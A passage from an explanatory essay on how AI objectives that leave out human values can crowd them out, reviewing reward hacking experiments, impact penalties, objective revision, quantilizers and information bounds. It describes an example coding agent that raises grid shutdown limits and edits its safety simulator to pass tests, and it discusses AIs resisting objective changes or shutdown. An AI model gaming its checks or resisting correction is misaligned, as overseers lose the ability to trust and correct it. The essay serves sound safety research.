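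Nayebi proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which any way of communicating needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Doubling the number of values doubles this figure, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 also doubles it.

This still sounds tractable, since a thousand values need only a thousand times as many bits as one. It becomes a problem if M is astronomically large. A world described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about 10¹⁵ possible states, and one described by 60 has about 10¹⁸. If people's values were so irregular that each state needed its own objective, no amount of discussion would cover them all.

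Nayebi's agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without errors. These assumptions strengthen the result, because real people and machines would presumably find agreement harder. But the proof concerns the worst case, and human values may be far from it. Someone who values friendship on Monday will probably value it on Tuesday, so one objective can cover a vast number of states. The model also requires every pair of agents to agree, including pairs of people, though an AI could treat two people well even if they disagreed. The theorem therefore shows that "all human values" is an intractable target only if those values are numerous and irregular enough, and nobody has measured whether they are.

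Another objection is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict human writing, already supplies most of the information. Thirty trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to roughly 10¹⁵ bits and include people's opinions about almost everything. If a model has learned a million candidate descriptions of what people want, picking out the right one takes only 20 more bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

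The objection shows that many of the bits the theorem counts take little extra effort to supply, since people had written the text anyway. It doesn't refute the theorem, which counts bits no matter when the AI receives them. The hard part may be getting the AI to act on the right description once it has one. Nayebi's definition of agreement doesn't cover this, because it compares only the agents' estimates.

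Nayebi recommends that people agree on a small set of values for the AI instead of trying to specify them all. Developers who take this advice will leave some values out on purpose, and those values will depend on indirect representation or some other support.

Nayebi also argues that large state spaces make reward hacking inevitable. An AI hacks its reward when it scores well by doing something its designers didn't want. Suppose the reward is badly wrong in one situation in a million. Developers who check 10,000 random situations have about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Such an error is a flaw in measurement, so it could harm even a value that the objective explicitly includes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also argue that a safe fixed objective would need an impractical amount of information, though they note that most reported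 reward hacking has been benign.

### When a good proxy stops being good

Laboratory studies of reward hacking usually begin with a proxy that seems sensible. Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as sensible if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that a base policy encounters. A base policy is some ordinary way of acting, such as the way people normally drive. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

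Laidlaw and colleagues found that optimising a proxy pushed the true reward below its starting level in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in a language model that learned from human feedback. In every case, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down once the AI optimised the proxy.

In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true goal is to reduce everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. Suppose, however, that ten cars are travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and holding one at a junction indefinitely lets the other nine travel at 60. The average speed rises to 54, but total commuting time also rises because the tenth driver never gets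 home.

This is mainly a flawed measurement, since speed is meant to indicate short journeys and stops doing so. The tenth driver loses his share of the road to the others, but the proxy includes his speed, so his journey isn't an omitted value. The language model is a clearer case of flawed measurement. If developers optimise it too hard against the learned reward, it eventually produces nonsense that the reward model scores highly. More generally, the definition covers any fall in true reward, so it doesn't distinguish values that lost resources from values that the proxy measured badly.

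Neth cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who had already found this kind of rise and fall when they trained systems against a simplified reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) helps explain why a high correlation gives so little security. Liu, Sun and Zheng ask how bad the true reward could be if all you know is its correlation with the proxy. They find no limit in situations that the base policy never encounters, because the correlation doesn't constrain the reward there.

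If the AI keeps to situations that the base policy sometimes encounters, Liu and colleagues prove that the true reward changes by at least

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the AI's gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the mix of situations it visits has shifted from the base policy's. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.9 and the AI raises the proxy by 2. If χ² is 8, the true reward rises by at least 0.93. If χ² is 29, the guaranteed minimum falls to −0.38, so people could end up worse off even though the proxy closely tracked the true reward under the base policy. A superintelligence would presumably visit situations much less like the base policy's than in this example.

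### Two goals at once

An AI with two goals should divide its effort between them if each has diminishing returns. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models do this. They ran two models through simple simulations in trials of 100 steps, telling each model its reward after every step.

Both models could usually keep one quantity near a target while random events disturbed it. They did much worse with two quantities at once. They often began well, then increased one far beyond its target, and sometimes stopped correcting the other. One model began consuming more at each step than at the step before. In a separate test, the models harvested two goods with diminishing returns, under a fixed limit on total consumption per step. Without a hint to balance the two, both models frequently maximised one good and completely neglected the other. An explicit hint helped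 a lot, though some runs still failed after a good start.

Most of these failures aren't cases of crowding out, although they resemble the argument on a small scale. The two target quantities were independent, so neglecting one freed nothing for the other. In the harvesting test, the models did move a scarce resource from one good to the other. But the reward included both goods, so neither was an omitted value, and the lopsided choice was a mistake by the reward's standard. It is worrying that the models behaved as if one goal had dropped out, but they did so because they weren't maximising what they had been told to maximise.

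In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest several explanations for the failures. The models may have started copying their own recent actions, or long repetition may have pushed them into an abnormal internal state. Or their training may have added up different kinds of reward with fixed weights, which makes it reasonable to put everything into one goal. They note that a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic combined helpfulness and harmlessness in this way. They haven't tested which explanation is right, and they leave open whether the failures come from the models' limited ability or from a bias in training.

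### Shops and feeds

Pihlakas and colleagues quote the results of Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models run a vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These are failures of competence, and they provide almost no evidence about what models do with values their objectives leave out. To show that pursuing profit leads a model to neglect other values, a test would need a model that ran the business well and earned more by, say, cutting the time it spent on refunds.

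Social media feeds are a more promising example, because a person can read only so many posts a day. If a feed ranked by clicks fills 45 of 50 places with quarrels, news from friends gets at most 5. Laidlaw and colleagues mention that hand-written rewards in recommendation systems have already made users' experience worse.

A worse experience could have other causes, however. Clicks may poorly measure what users enjoy, or quarrels may upset people as a side effect. To find crowding out, an audit would have to compare each person's ranked feed with a chronological one, count the places that each kind of post gained or lost, and establish that the ranking gave no weight to the kind that lost. A real feed may also preserve some of what it doesn't measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy platform, diversity falls to zero because it contributes nothing to revenue, but bored users leave a real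 platform, so some diversity could survive there because it helps keep them.

### From these systems to a superintelligence

None of these systems comes close to satisfying premise 5. The traffic AI controls a few simulated cars, and Northen and Wang's models only choose an option in a written scenario. If these systems leave most human values intact, that may be because they cannot affect them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about an AI that could put the land under every cathedral to other uses.

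These systems' failures are also an uncertain guide to how a superintelligence would fail. A more capable model might stop forgetting one of its two goals, just as it might stop forgetting to order crisps. But the breakdown of correlated proxies is more likely to get worse with capability, as extremal Goodhart would predict. Similarly, the kind answer to the patient became rarer as optimisation grew stronger relative to the penalty.

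In the simplest version of the argument, an AI starts with a short list of goals, but language models don't start that way. If developers built a superintelligence out of one, it would probably begin with habits that reflect many human values, including some that nobody chose to reward. Premise 1 might then be false of most values, and the danger would depend more on how much weight each value had. But these habits aren't yet terms in a utility function, and nobody knows which of them would last if the model became a consistent maximiser. One system prompt was enough to turn Northen and Wang's original model from usually protecting nature to almost never doing so.

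Researchers could run a more direct experiment with current technology. They could give a trained model a fixed budget, reward it for some uses of the budget but not for another that it had previously supported, and then strengthen the optimisation in stages. If the argument is right, spending on the unrewarded use would fall towards its floor. If it levelled off well above the floor even under the strongest optimisation, and the remaining spending brought no indirect reward, something in the model would be preserving a value that its reward left out.

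## Designs meant to spare omitted values

Researchers have proposed several designs meant to protect omitted values, so that developers don't have to depend on whatever tendencies a trained model happens to keep. Each design tries to make at least one of the five premises false.

### Holding everything else still

The most direct design forbids the AI to change anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a version of their robot that must keep every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. Its proxy is the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting levels:

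Ũ(listed) = U(listed, omitted at their starting levels).

This proxy equals true utility in every state the robot may enter (Proposition 2), because the omitted attributes stay at the levels the proxy assumes. Any gain in the proxy is therefore an equal gain in true utility. Premise 5 is false of this robot because the robot no longer controls the resources that omitted values use. But the proxy still has to trade off the listed attributes correctly, or the robot could repeat the restaurant AI's mistake.

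How much good the robot can do depends on where it starts. In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, a robot that starts with 2 units of each and holds beauty fixed can raise happiness to 4. The total rises from 4 to 6, close to the best possible 6.64, whereas an unrestricted happiness maximiser ends at 4.25. In the example of the platform that recommends posts, diversity and well-being start at 6.78 each, which uses almost the whole budget. A robot that must leave them unchanged has almost no budget left to improve anything else, so true utility stays at about 17.6, although 20 is possible.

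Freezing also stops omitted features from getting better. If nobody had listed clean rivers, the robot would have to leave a filthy river filthy.

The harder problem is that the robot needs to know what to hold still, and if engineers could list every omitted feature, they could put those features in the objective. Researchers have therefore tried to limit change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein, who would give the AI a large penalty for its impact on the world. They would compare the probabilities of different states of the world with the ones that would have held if the AI had never existed. The AI then maximises something like

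proxy score − λ · impact,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This attacks premise 4, because the penalty gives the AI a reason to keep the cathedral even though no term mentions beauty. It gives the AI the same kind of reason to keep billboards and diseases.

A single penalty that prevents harmful changes may also prevent helpful ones. Suppose that replacing the cathedral with a clinic changes the world by 1 unit and gains 2 points, while vaccinating the whole town changes it by 100 units and gains 150 points. To save the cathedral, λ must be more than 2, but any λ above 1.5 stops the vaccinations. Engineers could measure impact differently, so that demolishing old buildings counted for more and saving lives for less, but they would then be writing down what matters, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

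Penalising an AI for differences from a world without it creates other problems. An AI that cured a dying patient could reduce its penalty by making sure that she never did anything noticeable afterwards. And if a cathedral would have fallen down anyway, the penalty gives the AI no reason to repair it. Comparing the world with its starting state instead would give the AI a reason to keep the cathedral standing, but also to prevent every other change, including the ones people make for themselves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that impact limits will remain hard to implement robustly.

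### Changing the objective as the world changes

Engineers could let people revise the objective whenever something they value starts to suffer. A value might then be missing from the objective for a while without falling to its minimum, and Premise 1 would hold only temporarily.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add regular reviews to their model. At each review, people look at what has happened so far and either send the robot an objective or switch it off. Without further assumptions, the reviews don't help in the worst case, because the robot could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a trivial gain in advertising revenue before the next review. The best result people can guarantee is a gain of zero, which they get by switching the robot off at once (Proposition 3).

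They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never makes a change if it could get at least the same proxy score by changing some attribute less and no other attribute more. An efficient robot may demolish the cathedral to build a clinic, but it won't demolish one for no reason.

The next step is to choose what goes into the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

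(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the true utility that people gain from one more unit of resources spent on attribute i. Theorem 3 concerns an objective that lists the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, and that weighs them correctly given the present levels of the others. Near the starting state, any efficient change that raises this objective also raises true utility.

An efficient robot takes resources only from omitted attributes, where a unit is worth less to people, and spends them on listed ones, where it is worth more. But how much a unit of each attribute is worth shifts as the world changes. The gain from a small move is proportional to its size, while the error from treating that worth as constant can grow with the square of the move's size, so the guarantee holds only within a limited distance of the starting state.

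On the platform, where the budget limits the sum of squares, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. Revenue and engagement quality start at 2, with a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being start at 6.78, with a sensitivity of about 0.07. The designers were therefore right to list revenue and engagement quality at first. All four sensitivities are equal once every attribute reaches 5, where true utility peaks. If the designers stop the robot there, diversity and well-being survive even though the objective never included them.

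Proposition 4 covers a series of such steps. At each review, people list whichever attributes are most sensitive at that point, and true utility keeps rising as long as the robot can't leave the safe neighbourhood before the next review. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the world reaches its best state. Suppose the objective can list two attributes (J = 2), and the platform has revenue, engagement quality and diversity at 3 each and well-being at 8.54. The first three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply, even though true utility is 17.5, still below its maximum.

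Proposition 5 gets past this point by combining reviews with freezing. At each review, people list the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds everything else still. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the world then converges to the best feasible state. If the robot finishes each trade before the next review, it needs only three rounds here:

| Attributes traded | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
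|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 8.54 | 17.5 |
| Diversity and well-being | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| Engagement quality and diversity | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.40 | 19.4 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.0 |

Neth doubts that people could carry this out. They would have to measure every feature, since any of them might need to go into the objective next. They would also have to measure sensitivities, which means measuring true utility. People use proxies mainly because they can't measure these things, and if they could, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy. The robot must also hold fixed some features that perhaps nobody can measure. Neth also considers the convergence result's assumption of compactness too strong.

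He does accept the broader lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent the damage. He also mentions using several proxies together and making sure the AI does well on all of them. This helps if each proxy measures features that another omits, but a feature that none of them measures is no safer than before.

Speed is another problem. Suppose an objective is safe as long as the world changes by no more than 1 unit. If the AI changes the world by 0.1 units a day, people must review the objective every ten days, but at 1,000 units a day they must review it every 86 seconds. The scheme works for a superintelligence only if something slows the superintelligence enough for people to notice a loss, agree about it and respond.

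People must also remain able to revise the objective. An AI that maximises revenue and engagement can expect less of both if people change its goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, as Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to resist being switched off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their solution depends on preserving people's ability to revise the objective, and their model assumes that the robot obeys every new objective and every order to stop.

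### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, in which people build the best proxy they can, let the AI optimise it, and stop it as soon as true utility starts to fall. Then they try to build a better proxy and begin again. They don't need to measure each feature, or even the amount of true utility, as long as they can tell whether it is rising or falling.

This rule isn't guaranteed to reach the best state, or even one better than the starting state, because things may get worse immediately. On the platform, though, it would stop the robot shortly after true utility peaked at 20, while diversity and well-being were still close to 5.

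The peak is hard to notice because true utility falls only slightly at first, even while the omitted attributes fall fast, as the platform's figures showed. Ordinary variation could easily hide the change. Neth points out that the effects of optimisation may also arrive late, and that true utility may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster or someone else's interference. People would then have to work out what caused the fall before they knew whether to stop.

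The AI must also let people switch it off. Neth reports some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI to accept shutdown is arguably more tractable than building the best proxy for every state of the world.

Neth's rule protects the total value of the world, so an omitted value may be lost even if the rule works perfectly. In the ten-value example with square roots, an AI that omitted beauty but used ten times as many resources raised the value of the world from 10 to 30. If the total rose throughout, nobody following the rule would have had a reason to stop the AI, and beauty would have disappeared.

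### Being unsure what matters

An AI might instead be unsure what its objective should be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention a 2018 argument by Eckersley that AIs should always keep some of this uncertainty. Such uncertainty would weaken premise 1, because the AI would give some weight even to features that only might matter.

Let H be the health and happiness in a possible world and B its beauty. Suppose the AI is sure that H matters and gives a probability p to the hypothesis that B matters too. Its expected utility is

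(1 − p) · H + p · (H + B) = H + pB.

If the AI has to act on its current beliefs, a probability p that beauty matters has the same effect as giving beauty a weight of p. The AI keeps the cathedral only if p is more than 0.4, so a small probability doesn't protect it.

Uncertainty does more than a fixed weight if the AI can learn. Suppose p is 0.3 and the AI can ask the townspeople before it builds anything. With probability 0.3 they tell it that beauty matters, and it keeps a cathedral worth 15. Otherwise it builds a clinic worth 12. The expected value of asking is

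0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 12 = 12.9,

compared with 12 for demolishing the cathedral straight away. The AI should therefore ask, as long as asking takes up less than 0.9 units. It also has a reason to stop if someone objects, because the objection may be evidence about what matters.

For any p up to 0.4, the gain from asking is 3p. If the AI becomes confident too early and p drops to, say, one in a thousand, the gain is only 0.003 units, and the AI will ask only if asking has almost no downside.

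If p is zero, the AI never has such a reason, however many people protest. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on evidence, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If p starts at 0.01 and the AI sees evidence that is 100 times more likely if beauty matters than if it doesn't, p rises to about 0.5, which is enough to save the cathedral.

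A value nobody thought of could easily be missing from the AI's hypotheses as well as from its list of terms. Engineers might add a catch-all hypothesis that something in the present world matters for reasons nobody has identified. But this would act much like an impact penalty, because the AI wouldn't know which parts of the present world mattered and would have to protect it in general.

The stakes of each hypothesis matter as much as its probability. If garden gnomes are worth a billion units each under one hypothesis, an AI that gives that hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance counts each gnome as 1,000 units and might demolish the clinic to make room for gnomes. Engineers would need some way to compare the scales of different hypotheses.

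Neth considers whether decision theory could supply the right objective without anyone having to write it down. According to theorems in that field, an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised some utility function. But these axioms require only consistency, and an AI that obeyed them "could still kill everyone". Telling the AI to learn people's preferences as well doesn't avoid the problem, because under suitable assumptions learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function, which Neth thinks is no easier than building a proxy.

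### Picking at random from the better plans

Other designs challenge premise 2 by limiting how hard the AI pursues its objective, rather than repairing the objective. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known of these, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, describes a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market. Its utility function leaves out whether it accidentally causes a crash, which its operators care about.

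A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under a trusted way of acting, such as the way human traders behave. It ranks the actions by how well they score on the objective, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their original probabilities. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in the same proportions. With q = 1 the AI imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it behaves more like a maximiser.

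Write P(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's. The quantilizer gives actions below the cut-off a probability of zero, and divides the probabilities of those above it by q so that they add up to one. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be the harm that the action does, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding over all the actions gives

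Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a) · h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The bound holds without anyone specifying the harm, so it covers damage to values that nobody has listed. If q is 0.01 and human traders cause a crash once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that a quantilizer lets engineers trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it. It compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, which is very likely to be safe. But a quantilizer picks from a smaller heap, which may well include the rotten apple. If one human plan in 1,000 is disastrous and all the disastrous plans are in the top 1 per cent, a quantilizer that picks at random from that 1 per cent will pick a disaster one time in ten. If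 one human plan in 100 is disastrous, every plan in the top 1 per cent could be, and the quantilizer would then be certain to pick a disaster.

The bound also covers only one choice at a time. If each decision carries a risk of one in 10,000, a thousand independent decisions carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent. If a disaster requires two particular actions together, and the AI draws each separately from the top 1 per cent of options for that action, the bound rises from 100 times the base risk to 10,000 times.

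Safety also reduces performance. If the scores of human plans are normally distributed, plans in the top 1 per cent (q = 0.01) average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a trillion plans would score about 7. Lowering q to 0.0001 raises the average to about 4 standard deviations, but it also raises the limit on harm from 100 times the base level to 10,000 times.

The same inequality limits how often a quantilizer chooses unusually good actions. If one human research plan in a billion would cure a certain disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose such a plan at most once in 10 million attempts on average. It would therefore be little help to people who want a superintelligence to find ideas that humans almost never have.

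A quantilizer protects against rare disasters much better than it protects against ordinary crowding out. Suppose human planners spend anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent of a town's budget on beauty, with every share equally likely, and that spending less on beauty always leaves more for health and happiness. In the top 1 per cent of plans, beauty gets at most 0.1 per cent of the budget, so the quantilizer spends 0.05 per cent on it on average, which is 99 per cent less than the average planner's 5 per cent. This doesn't violate the bound, because the shortfall from the most that any planner spends only doubles, from 5 per cent of the budget to 9.95 per cent.

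Nobody has a standard way to build a quantilizer either. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant described training one as an open problem. Choosing q is also difficult, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open question when an agent could adjust a similar threshold itself as it learns about its surroundings. Cross and colleagues still see quantilizers as one possible way forward, because people who discover a mistake in the objective might find them easier to control or redirect than a maximiser, which could try to get round the correction.

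### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues argue that a fixed objective becomes dangerous only when the AI pursuing it is capable enough. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. Training an AI to copy human actions, by contrast, scores the actions themselves.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An AI that knows nothing about the world or about what people want will probably do little good or harm. For example, a humanoid robot with a random, untrained neural network will fall over and lie there. They call the best expected result from such ignorance the contemporary value, V₀. An AI that understands the world perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to what people want may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. The best expected result in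 this case is the primordial value, which they assume is close to zero. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, V†, somewhere between these two values.

Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Here V₀ is the value of the grid as people run it now. The agent's objective counts power cuts and the results of safety simulations. Most cuts happen when high sensor readings trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent raises the shutdown limits. It then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. This leaves the grid at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers could forbid this trick once they had seen it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

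Theorem 1 gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. In bits, it is at least

(1/a) · [V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v))].

Here v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and a measures attainability. Each outcome has some probability that a fully informed agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be, and a is the highest of these probabilities. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to cover a long list of alternatives.

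If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. The formula alone doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice, because an outcome in their model is an entire future history. Describing one history might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of histories. A million terabytes is about 8,000 times the 10¹⁵ bits in a large training set.

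Theorem 1 assumes that the AI can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another, although human values are clearly more regular than that. A second theorem groups outcomes of equal value and uses the attainability of groups instead of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if a group contains a million equally good outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the chance that at least one is possible is about 63 per cent, and the factor 1/a falls from a million to about 1.6. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends heavily on how varied the good outcomes are.

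If engineers can't supply that much information, they can limit the AI. Marklund and colleagues consider an AI that is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policies, the same kind of penalty that developers use on language models. It chooses each policy with a probability proportional to exp(λ · score), where λ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that however few bits people can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ will produce an average result better than V₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and it requires only some chance that policies which looked equally good in advance will turn out to differ.

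Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good in advance. In fact, 500 are worth 0.4 and score 0 on the proxy, 499 are worth 0.6 and score 1, and one ruins everything, so is worth 0, but scores 2.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of choosing the ruinous policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.54 |
| 2.5 | 2.2% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.01 |

Mild pressure mostly moves the AI from the mediocre policies to the better ones, because there are many of both, while strong pressure leads it to the one policy that the proxy overrates. An AI with λ at 2.5 does best on average, but it is 22 times as likely to ruin everything as one that chooses at random, and some people would think that risk too great for a small gain.

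The law guarantees that a suitable amount of pressure exists, but it provides no way to find that amount or to predict how large the gain will be. Engineers who don't know which policy is ruinous can't simply rule it out, so they have to guess where the average begins to fall. They already limit pressure by using such penalties and by stopping an AI's training early. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also reduce how much good an AI can do. They suggest that an AI that kept learning people's preferences as it worked might reduce the risk with less loss of capability, since it wouldn't need a complete objective at the start. For this to work with a superintelligence, people would again have to notice what the AI was neglecting, and tell it, before the neglected thing was gone.
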